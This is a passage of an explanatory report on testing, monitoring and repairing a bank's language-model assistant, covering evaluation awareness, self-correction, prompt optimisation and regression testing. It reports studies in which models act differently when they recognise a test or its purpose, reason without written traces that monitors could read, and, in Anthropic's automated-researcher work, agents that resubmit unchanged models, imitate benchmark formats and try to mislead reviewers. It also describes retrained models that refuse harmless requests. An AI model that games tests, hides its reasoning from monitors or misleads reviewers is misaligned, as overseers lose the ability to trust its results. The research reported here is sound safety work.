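Two model judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. But answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. References to being tested appeared in 11 to 15 per cent of the reasoning from the original Qwen and the versions trained on medical advice. The share rose to 75 per cent when the prompt contained 100 harmful exchanges, and that condition produced no measurable drift.

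This is limited evidence that test recognition did not cause the results. The study had no questions from real users, so it could only compare more test-like questions with less test-like ones. Kaplan says that the study cannot rule out test recognition as a cause, and it did not test a model that deliberately conceals drift.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested also depends on the model writing down that it has noticed. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技,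 reports that AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are being monitored, and that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. If models can do more without writing it down, a model's silence about a test is weaker evidence that it hasn't recognised the test.

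Recognising a test doesn't always improve the result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' choices in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable choices in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. A model may therefore fail a test because it has misread the test's purpose, even though it would behave well with a real user.

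Another experiment found a change in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. When a line was added saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. peralice calls these results tentative because the work took only a couple of days. They don't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line told the models what the test measured as well as that it was a test.

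How much a model's conduct changes when it recognises a test is more informative than how often it recognises one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's reviewers used tools that read the model's internal activity, and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the report says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model's conduct better or worse, or by how much.

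The bank can make a modest version of the comparison with real use by collecting conversations in which customers asked about someone else's account, grading the replies by the same rule as its privacy tests, and comparing the two pass rates. The real and test requests need to be similar in difficulty, or the comparison will reflect differences between the questions instead of the assistant's behavior. If the assistant passes every test but reveals other people's balances to real customers, the bank should act on what the conversations show and rewrite the tests.

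## Using failed tests to make the model correct itself

After a failed test, someone at the bank can edit the prompt by hand. The system can also do part of the repair itself, in one of three loops. They differ in what reveals the error and in what changes as a result:

| Loop | What reveals the error | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Live retry | A check that needs no answer key, such as whether the JSON is valid | One reply |
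| Self-review | The model's own opinion of its answer | One reply |
| Repair from failed tests | A mismatch with the answer key | The prompt or the weights, and so all later replies |

### Retrying a live reply that fails a check

Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy Assertions*, built live retries into DSPy, a framework for programming applications that call language models. The developer writes a condition that replies must meet, and an error message for when they don't. The loop has five steps:

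1. The program sends the prompt and receives a reply.
2. Code checks the reply against the condition.
3. If the reply passes, the program moves on.
4. If it fails, the program adds the failed reply and the error message to the prompt and asks again.
5. If the reply still fails after a set number of retries, an "Assert" condition stops the program with an error, while a "Suggest" condition logs a warning and lets the program continue.

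In one example, an application answers a complicated question by searching twice. One condition limits each search query to 100 characters, and another requires the second query to differ from the first. These two conditions raised the accuracy of the final answers by 3.4 to 14.4 per cent. In a task to write quizzes as JSON, the share in the correct format rose from 37.6 to 98.8 per cent. Chrome for Developers also recommends moving code checks from the test suite into the application and retrying automatically when one fails.

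The bank could use an "Assert" for privacy, because showing an error message is better than revealing another customer's balance. Fees are harder to check because the bank has no answer key for a live question, but code can confirm that every dollar amount in the reply appears somewhere in the fee schedule. That would catch an invented fee but not $15 copied from the wrong row, which the fee test would catch.

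Retries also hide drift from anyone who sees only the final reply. Suppose the assistant's JSON is invalid 10 per cent of the time in May and 30 per cent in June, and the program allows two retries. If the attempts are independent, customers see a failure 0.1 per cent of the time in May and 2.7 per cent in June. The bank should instead track how often the first attempt passes.

Faulty tests can make a model less accurate. *ExeCRE* (2026) examines models that correct their own programs using automatically generated tests. In one case, the first program was correct but failed a generated test because the reference program behind the test was unreliable. ExeCRE discards tests from reference programs with a reliability score below 0.95. With ConTested, a rival method that often raised false alarms, the models were never as accurate as they were without any correction.

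### Self-review and the arithmetic of second thoughts

In self-review, the model gets no outside signal:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The program sends back the question and the answer, and asks the model to look for mistakes.
3. The model writes a revised answer, which replaces the original.

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and *w* the share of right answers that it spoils. The review gains (1 − *a*)*r* and loses *aw*, so

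new accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r* − *aw*

Suppose *a* = 0.90, *r* = 0.40 and *w* = 0.05. The review looks worthwhile, because it is eight times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. But the new accuracy is

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 − 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.895

Out of 1,000 answers, the review repairs 40 of the 100 wrong ones and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones. Rearranging the formula shows that a review helps only if *a* is below *r*/(*r* + *w*), which is 0.889 here. A more accurate model must therefore spoil right answers less often for the review to help.

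Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses the same formula and provides a real case very close to this example. Llama 3.1 70B answered 89.3 per cent of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly. Its review repaired 35.0 per cent of the wrong answers and spoiled 5.4 per cent of the right ones, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B also repaired 35.0 per cent of its wrong answers, on school arithmetic, and spoiled 19.1 per cent of the right ones. Yet its accuracy rose from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent, because it had so few right answers to lose. (A first score of 17.4 per cent is suspiciously low for school arithmetic. Zhang counts unreadable answers as wrong, so part of the gain may come from tidier formatting.)

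### The negative finding of 2023

Jie Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* in 2023. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Huang's team found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and that some earlier successes had relied on the correct answers. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues argued in a 2024 review that researchers had often overstated the benefits of self-correction because of impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons.

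If the model has to revise only the answers that don't match the answer key, it never changes a right answer, so *w* in the formula is zero. In the example above, accuracy would then rise to 0.94 instead of falling to 0.895. But the bank can't do this for a customer's question, because it would already need to know the answer.

One response was to train models to correct themselves. According to *AhaPro* (2026), a study of sudden insights in models' reasoning, SCoRe (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) does this with multi-turn reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make highly scored outputs more likely, and the multi-turn version covers the revision as well as the first answer. *AhaPro* also cites evidence that models correct their reasoning better when they are shown where the error is, so finding the error seems to be a large part of the problem.

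Results from 2025 were still mostly negative for models that answer without extended reasoning. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five such models reviewed their answers and made 342 worse and 233 better, a net loss of 2.1 per cent. When a model spoiled a right answer, 69.6 per cent of the time it had found a fault that wasn't there. The loss was greater on easy questions (2.6 per cent) than on hard ones (1.1 per cent), as the formula would predict. Extra rounds of review don't reliably help either. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model might fix a mistake in the first round and introduce another in the third. On multiple-choice questions, models rarely changed a wrong choice.

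### Self-review in current models

The early finding no longer holds as a general rule, but it still holds for some models and tasks. Stav and colleagues tested five recent models on several kinds of problem, and self-review improved the pooled results on every benchmark. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks and found that self-review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows how much the results vary, with models from Zhang in the first two rows and models from Stav and colleagues in the rest.

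| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, school arithmetic | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 86.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, hard multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 85.1% |

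In the logic problems, the model had to set each variable to true or false so that a long formula came out true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. All five models improved, by 3 to 30 points, and none changed more than 2.1 per cent of its answers from right to wrong. But Claude Haiku 4.5 gained nothing on multiple-choice reasoning, where it had no simple way to check its answers and changed over a third of its right answers to wrong ones.

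Results for reasoning models are also mixed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill gained 6.5 points on arithmetic. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which at first got 92.5 per cent of the same questions right, corrected 27 wrong answers but changed 31 right answers to wrong ones. About half of its reasoning hit a length limit, so this is weak evidence of how it would do with a higher limit. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained 1.1 points on multiple choice, which could be chance. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models gain less because they already correct themselves while working out their first answer.

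Another reason may be that strong models' mistakes are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 repaired 68 per cent of its errors in three rounds, while a stronger DeepSeek model repaired 20 per cent. Calculation slips made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors and 22 per cent of DeepSeek's. If this pattern holds generally, *r* falls as *a* rises, and a review becomes less useful for both reasons.

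Neither Stav and colleagues nor Zhang tested the strongest models of late 2026, so we have to use the formula to judge whether a review would help them. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time on Humanity's First Exam, so *r* would have to be more than 44 times as large as *w* for a review to help. Astra also nearly always failed the same few prompts, which suggests that asking again would correct few of its errors.

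The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang tried five review instructions on 11 models, using the same first answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, with a neutral instruction lowering it least. Pressing the model to change its answer made more right answers wrong than it corrected wrong ones.

### A drifted model as its own reviewer

Drift makes self-review less trustworthy, because the change that produced the wrong answer may also affect the review. If an update has made the bank's assistant read the wrong row of the fee schedule, it will probably read the same row when it reviews its answer and approve $15. Even a successful review may correct only the reply, not the model. Kaplan's retrained Qwen gave acceptable answers after reasoning, although its weights had changed.

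An outside check is the best remedy where one exists. For example, the bank's program could look up the transfer fee itself and compare it with the reply. Where code can't check the reply, a different model can review it. The review then doesn't depend on the drifted model, but both models could still make the same mistake, as model judges often do.

The bank can use its known-answer tests to decide whether to switch on a review. It runs the suite with and without the review, then calculates *r* and *w* by checking the replies against the answer key. A suite of 200 tests with a 90 per cent pass rate is too small to estimate *r* precisely, because only 20 replies are wrong. If the review repairs eight of them, the standard error of *r* is 11 percentage points.

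A program can also try to predict which answers need review. In Zhang's trials, reviewing every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on the reading questions from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while reviewing only the answers a program chose raised it to 86.0. But on a test of causal reasoning, the same approach left Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1 per cent, compared with 83.7 when every answer was reviewed. Zhang describes these results as exploratory. A bank that wanted to use such a program would have to test it on its own questions.

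### Rewriting the prompt from failed tests

Live retries and self-review leave the system as it was, so it can make the same mistake tomorrow. A repair from failed tests changes the system itself. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, do this by having a language model rewrite the prompt, while the weights stay the same:

1. Divide the tests into a feedback set, which the rewriting model may read, and a validation set, which only scores the candidates. Keep a third set out of the process entirely.
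2. Score the current prompt on the validation set. It is the first candidate.
3. Choose a candidate at random from those that do best on at least one validation question, favouring those that lead on many.
4. Run it on a small batch from the feedback set, and record the replies, the scores and the grader's comments.
5. Give the prompt and these records to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
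6. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If it scores higher, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the candidates.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the budget runs out, then choose the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

Step 3 keeps a prompt that is mediocre overall but solves a question no other prompt can. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always improving the current best prompt.

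Comments help because a score alone doesn't show why an answer failed. In the bank's format test, the comment "invalid: the field 'currency' is missing" shows the rewriting model what to fix.

Agrawal and colleagues revised prompts to raise GPT-4.1 Mini's average across six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2 per cent, and that of the smaller Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changed Qwen's weights, reached 48.9 and used 24,000 runs per task, compared with about 3,900 for prompt revision. It beat prompt revision on one of the six benchmarks, a mathematics competition. Prompts written for Qwen also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points. This is encouraging for a bank whose provider retires a model, because a prompt that fixed the old model may also work on its replacement.

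### The answer key covers only the tests

The crudest fix for a failure on the arithmetic test would be to add "17 × 23 is 391" to the system prompt. The assistant would then pass the test every time but be no better at 17 × 24. The same problem affects every fix that uses an answer key. Customers ask questions that have no key, so passing the test after a fix is evidence about their questions only if the fix generalises.

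Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much access to the key can inflate a score. Accuracy was 95.3 per cent when the model that rewrote the prompt had access to the test questions and 73.4 per cent when it didn't.

Automatic repairs rarely copy an answer so openly. More often they add narrow rules. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, use the example of counting objects in a list. A broad rule is to list every item before giving the total. A narrow rule is to count tomatoes as vegetables, which helps only if the question mentions tomatoes. As a prompt collects narrow rules, it becomes longer and less useful, and they express this as

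inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope)

where scope is the share of inputs to which a rule applies. A 200-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 scores 20, while an 800-token prompt with an average scope of 0.3 scores 560. Nobody can measure scope exactly, so TextReg asks a language model to sort each proposed correction into general rules, patches for a single case and changes of style, and keeps only the general rules. On tasks that differed from the training examples, it beat two other methods of rewriting prompts by up to 11.8 and 16.5 per cent.

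In the bank's prompt, "If someone asks about wiring money abroad, say $25" is a patch that will be wrong when the fee changes, whereas "Take every fee from the schedule supplied with the question" is a general rule. A person reading the new prompt can often tell whether it contains a patch or a general rule, which is an advantage of repairing prompts rather than weights.

### Held-out tests and lucky winners

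Held-out tests show whether a repair generalises, because the repair was made without their answers. In 17 runs where Mitra and Mahmud's method returned a rewritten prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 on held-out ones. The validation score improved in 12 of those runs, but the held-out score fell in three of the 12.

Choosing the best of several prompts can also cause such a gap, even without memorising, because it favours prompts that scored well by luck. Suppose ten prompts all have a true pass rate of 70 per cent, and each is tested on 24 validation questions. The standard error of each score is 9.4 points, and if the results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 14 points above its true rate on average. With 400 questions, the excess would be about 3.5 points.

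In two studies that each used 24 validation tasks, the validation results did not match the held-out results. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) raised the score on 500 held-out tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks. The paper attributes the gap to choosing from a small sample with a noisy judge. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of the 24 validation questions right, but their scores differed by ten questions out of 120 on the held-out set.

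Held-out tests become less reliable as they are reused. If the bank tries five repairs and keeps the one that does best on the held-out tests, it has used those tests to choose the repair and needs new ones for an unbiased estimate of how well it works. Chrome for Developers suggests a "final exam" before each release, with 1,000 inputs drawn at random from a large pool that the team hasn't used. It also suggests having a language model write the pool, which makes this practical. But invented customers may be more articulate than real ones, so the bank would do better to include questions from its own chat records.

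### Repairs that break other answers

A prompt applies to every question, so a new line that repairs one answer can spoil another. Mitra and Mahmud counted both effects on held-out questions:

| Task and model | Newly right | Newly wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal evidence, GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 9 | −1 of 49 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 23 | +8 of 393 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 12 | 2 | +10 of 42 |
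| Privacy, GPT-4.1 Mini | 10 | 0 | +10 of 38 |

On the legal questions, a third of the results changed, but the score barely moved. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, and a null test with the old prompt would show how many.

Adding even an irrelevant sentence to a prompt can make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues ran their method in reverse, searching for additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. A few pieces of trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins lowered its score from 76 to 10 per cent. Most of its replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. A person reading that prompt would hardly have expected it to fail, though an ordinary edit is unlikely to do this much harm, since the search was designed to find a harmful combination.

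The reply to this objection is to rerun the whole suite after every repair. Suppose the bank's assistant sometimes reveals other people's balances. The bank writes 40 such requests, uses 20 to rewrite the prompt and holds out the other 20. It also has 20 requests from customers who want their own balance:

| Tests | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 privacy requests used in the repair | 14 | 20 |
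| 20 held-out privacy requests | 14 | 15 |
| 20 customers asking for their own balance | 19 | 11 |

The bank should reject this repair, even though the first row alone looks like a complete success. The held-out requests suggest that the new prompt mostly fits the wording of the 20 requests it was written for, and the last row shows that the assistant now turns away many customers with legitimate questions.

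### Anthropic's automated researchers

The largest of these experiments repaired weights instead of prompts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe work from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which AI agents retrained other models. They chose ten failures, such as sycophancy and revealing private information, and small open-weight models that showed them. For each failure, the process was:

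1. Agents survey the published research.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each propose a training method and describe it in writing before seeing any result.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark questions or copy a stronger model's answers.
4. Each agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate program scores the result on three to five benchmarks for the failure and on three tests of general ability.
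6. The agents read one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.
7. A held-out benchmark, which the agents never see, shows whether the improvement generalises.

The agents know which benchmarks they have to improve, but not the questions. A longer version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, lists the benchmarks. These are five of the ten sets:

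| Failure | Benchmarks used for improvement | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench, where the user keeps pushing back |
| Obeying harmful requests in disguise | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT, with an unseen kind of disguise |
| Obeying instructions hidden in documents | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent, where the model uses tools |
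| Making unsupported claims | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits, on checking summaries |
| Violating privacy | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench questions on EU data-protection law |

The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. For example, raising a result from 0.60 to 0.70, when 1 is perfect, scores 0.25. An agent's overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so it is zero if the result on any benchmark doesn't improve. An agent can't win by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

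For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Further trials show how much this depended on using several benchmarks. When a team had to improve performance only on Open-Prompt-Injection, its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap there. On two related held-out benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9 per cent on the other.

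A larger trial on harmful requests gave the same result. Three teams worked on one benchmark each, and the typical agent's best method closed between 24.2 and 79.2 per cent of the gap on it. On benchmarks the team had not seen, the average change was close to zero. If Chen, Wen and Kirchner had scored the methods only on the benchmarks used for improvement, all the methods would have looked successful. They recommend using as many benchmarks as possible.

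They also used Petri, a tool in which one model invents conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the replies from 1 to 10, where lower is better. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On hidden instructions, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, in the same order. The winner's lead over the mid-ranked method therefore brought little or no improvement outside the benchmarks, though this comparison covers only two failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the conversations. It was a different model from the researchers but came from the same company.

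### What the retraining cost

The retrained models became worse at following instructions. On IFEval, which checks requirements such as length and format, scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. All ten methods still passed the check on general ability, because it rejected a method only if its 95 per cent interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 prompts, a score must fall by roughly 11 to 13 points to fail that check. An ordinary significance test on two samples of that size would detect a fall of about 9 or 10 points, and comparing the results prompt by prompt might detect a smaller one. Ten falls out of ten would also be very unlikely if nothing had changed, even allowing for the prompts and models that the runs shared. The paper states that the methods "largely" preserve general ability, which is more careful than the blog's wording.

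Correcting failures can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. One run tried to repair ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused more harmless requests. The best version that passed all the checks scored 21.6. Without a test of harmless requests, they would have chosen the higher-scoring version.

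Some agents also tried to cheat. The monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent created training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer, with some cases involving more than one of these tactics. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

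If a bank automates its own repairs, a program that is allowed to rerun a failed test until it passes will eventually report a repair it hasn't made. The program that proposes a repair should not control the scoring. It should get a fixed number of runs for each change, and the bank should keep every result, including the failures.

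## How far the comparison with software unit testing holds

Programmers rerun their whole test suite after every repair, and the bank should do the same with its assistant. Other habits from software testing work less well on a language model. This table compares a unit test of the `multiply` function with a known-answer test of the assistant:

| Property | Unit test | Known-answer test |
|---|---|---|
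| Repeatability | Nearly always the same result | The result can vary when nothing has changed |
| Isolation | Runs one function | Runs the whole model, and often the whole application |
| Locating the fault | A failure points to a few lines of code | A failure points to no particular weights |
| Right answer | One value | Sometimes a value, often a condition |
| Coverage | Share of code lines that the tests run | No agreed measure |
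| Cost per run | Almost nothing | From a fraction of a cent to several dollars |
| What a pass proves | The function is right for that input until the code changes | One reply was acceptable |

Some of these differences are matters of degree. Bhardwaj (2026, *AgentAssay*) cites research in which 2 to 16 per cent of test failures in large software projects came from "flaky" tests, whose results vary even when the code hasn't changed. Programmers treat flakiness as a defect and try to remove it, but people testing a language model usually can't remove the variation.

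A test that goes through the live application is also closer to what programmers call an end-to-end test, which checks that all the parts work together but isn't expected to identify the faulty line of code.

### Program code around the model

Much of the bank's assistant is ordinary program code, and ordinary unit tests work on it. Suppose one function reads the fee out of the model's JSON. A programmer can test that function without calling the model at all, by giving it a stored reply:

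```
def test_reads_fee():
    stored_reply = '{"amount": 25, "currency": "USD"}'
    assert read_fee(stored_reply) == 25
```

This test costs nothing, gives the same result every time and points to `read_fee` when it fails. Other stored replies can omit a field or give the amount as "25 dollars" to test how the function handles bad input. A format check on a live reply is just as exact, even though the next reply may differ.

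Developers often neglect these tests. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten popular open-source agents and identified the lines of code that depend on the model's output, such as those that run the model's tool calls. The projects' own tests ran only 44 per cent of those lines on average, with 93 per cent for Kimi Code and 5 per cent for RD-Agent.

Xiong and colleagues then built a program that uses a language model to write such tests. It found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, 88 of them previously unknown, and the developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared. It detected only 43 of 250 bugs from the projects' histories, though the best competing method detected two.

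### One set of weights for every answer

If a programmer changes the function `read_fee`, this can affect other code that uses its result, but the programmer can look up which code does. A language model has no separate part for fees, so nobody can list in advance which other answers will change when someone retrains it to fix the fee answer.

Even training on examples of good conduct can make a model behave worse. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained four models on such examples in one area and tested them in a matched area. Conduct there worsened for all four models and all three pairs of areas. Tests of general conduct showed no substantial increase in bad behaviour, so a team that ran only those tests would probably have approved the training.

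A repair can also work under one system prompt and fail under another. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of good conduct. On eight standard questions, one repaired model gave bad answers only 0.1 per cent of the time. But when a system prompt about coding came first, a repaired model still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight. If the bank uses one model for both its public assistant and its programmers' helper, it should test any retrained version under both system prompts.

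### The case for existing discipline

Fisher holds that testing a language model applies an existing discipline to a new object. The best argument for this view is that most of the mistakes teams make are old ones. They edit prompts without recording the earlier version, run tests only when someone remembers to, and release changes without looking at the test results. Programmers solved these problems with version control and automatic checks, and both work on prompts without modification.

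A software project normally requires every unit test to pass, but Fisher's automatic check requires only 60 per cent of the 28 scenarios to pass. Fisher plans to raise this to 80 per cent once the code and grading criteria settle.

With a pass threshold of 80 per cent, 23 scenarios have to pass. If each has an independent 85 per cent chance of passing, an unchanged assistant will fall short in about 24 per cent of runs, and a programmer who treated each of those failures as a bug would waste a lot of time.

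### The toxicity study

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) argues that regression testing has to change fundamentally for language models. Its case study used five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023. Each model labelled texts as toxic or non-toxic, at temperature 0, with four prompts. The texts were 1,000 online comments, 41 of them toxic, and 174 discussions on GitHub, 74 of them toxic.

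This table gives the accuracy on the online comments, with the oldest model on the left:

| Prompt | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 80.3% | 86.2% | 76.7% | 67.1% | 68.8% |
| Short instruction after the text | 58.7% | 81.4% | 74.3% | 74.5% | 51.8% |
| Detailed instruction | 86.1% | 93.8% | 91.5% | 92.8% | 73.3% |
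| Short instruction and two examples | 82.2% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 77.4% | 82.0% |

The detailed instruction was the best prompt for the first four models, but on the last one it scored 8.7 points lower than the prompt with examples. The update from 0301 to 0613 lowered the short instruction's score by 9.6 points but raised the scores of the other three prompts. At the time, developers who requested plain "gpt-3.5-turbo" would have received that update without notice.

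Ma and colleagues treated every older and newer pair of models as a possible update, which gives 80 combinations of update, prompt and text set. Accuracy fell in 58.8 per cent of them. That figure overstates how often updates reduced accuracy, because it counts the same weak model several times. In their results for the four updates between consecutive releases, accuracy fell 16 times and rose 16 times.

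Their findings about individual answers support their argument more strongly. Over all the updates, 10.9 per cent of predictions went from right to wrong. Even when overall accuracy improved, at least one right answer became wrong 87.9 per cent of the time. Chance doesn't explain all of these regressions, because in 63.8 per cent of them the model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs at a higher temperature. A rule against updates that break even one test would therefore block nearly every update, including most of those that improved accuracy.

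Accuracy may have changed partly because the models became more or less likely to call a text toxic. A program that labelled every online comment non-toxic would be right 95.9 per cent of the time, which beats every score in the table. The update from text-davinci-002 to 003 raised average accuracy on the comments by 11.8 points and lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8. Both changes would follow if the newer model labelled fewer texts toxic, since few of the comments were toxic and many of the discussions were. That would also explain why 90 per cent of the GitHub regressions were toxic discussions. Ma and colleagues suggest a change in training method as the cause, which is compatible with this explanation.

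### What has to change

From these results, Ma and colleagues draw three demands:

- A test should cover a group of similar cases, which they call a slice, and fail only when the group's score drops by more than a set amount.
- Developers should record the version of the prompt along with the version of the model, because the best prompt for one model may be a poor one for the next.
- Tests have to allow for random variation.

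Slices can show where a system has become worse. Discussions about politics made up 25.7 per cent of the toxic GitHub discussions but 33.3 per cent of the regressions among them. However, that slice contains only 19 discussions, so if 6 per cent of answers flip by chance, its minimum detectable drift is about 16 points. The bank would need far more tests to monitor each kind of question separately, so it should have slices only for the kinds that matter most.

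Recording prompt versions is ordinary version control, which supports Fisher. But the old rules do fail when results vary randomly. Bhardwaj proposes adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. Suppose the bank requires a pass rate of 90 per cent. If 95 of 100 replies pass, the 95 per cent interval runs from 88.8 to 97.8 per cent, so the verdict is inconclusive. If 380 of 400 pass, the interval runs from 92.4 to 96.7 per cent, and the suite passes.

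Ma and colleagues are right about how to read a result, and Fisher already accepts this by using a percentage threshold. But "fundamental" is too strong a word for the change. It is new to programmers, but factories have long judged batches of goods by samples.

Running enough samples can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall takes about 100 runs of each scenario, so one check of a 50-scenario suite would need 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent task, that check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about 3 cents each, and at that price the same check would cost about $150.

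In those experiments, sequential testing, which means stopping as soon as the evidence is clear, cut the number of runs by 78 per cent. Bhardwaj also reports a saving of 100 per cent from analysing stored records instead of running the agent again. The bank could use stored records to try out a new grader, but not to detect an update that happened after the records were made.

### What a pass proves

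Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, explained why testing can be used to show that a program has bugs but "never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years, so any feasible test would have covered a negligible fraction of them.

A language model has far more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens.

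Dijkstra's rule has exceptions. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if the number of inputs is small. If the bank's fee calculator accepts 12 kinds of transfer, a programmer can check all 12. This doesn't work for the assistant, even with a single prompt, because the assistant may answer that prompt correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

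Dijkstra's remedy was to reason about the program's structure instead of treating it as a black box. A programmer can do that with `multiply`, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to prove that it will always quote the right fee, so the bank has to rely on samples.

A sample can at least set a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with *n* passes is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

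(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 passes with no failures, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. After 3,000, the limit is 0.1 per cent. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and warns that seeing no harm in a trial does not prove a treatment harmless.

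One per cent can still be a lot. If the assistant has 5,000 conversations a day, 300 passes are consistent with up to 50 bad ones daily. The limit also depends on several assumptions that are easy to break:

- **The prompts have to be a random sample of real use.** If the bank's staff wrote the 300 questions, the limit applies only to questions like those.
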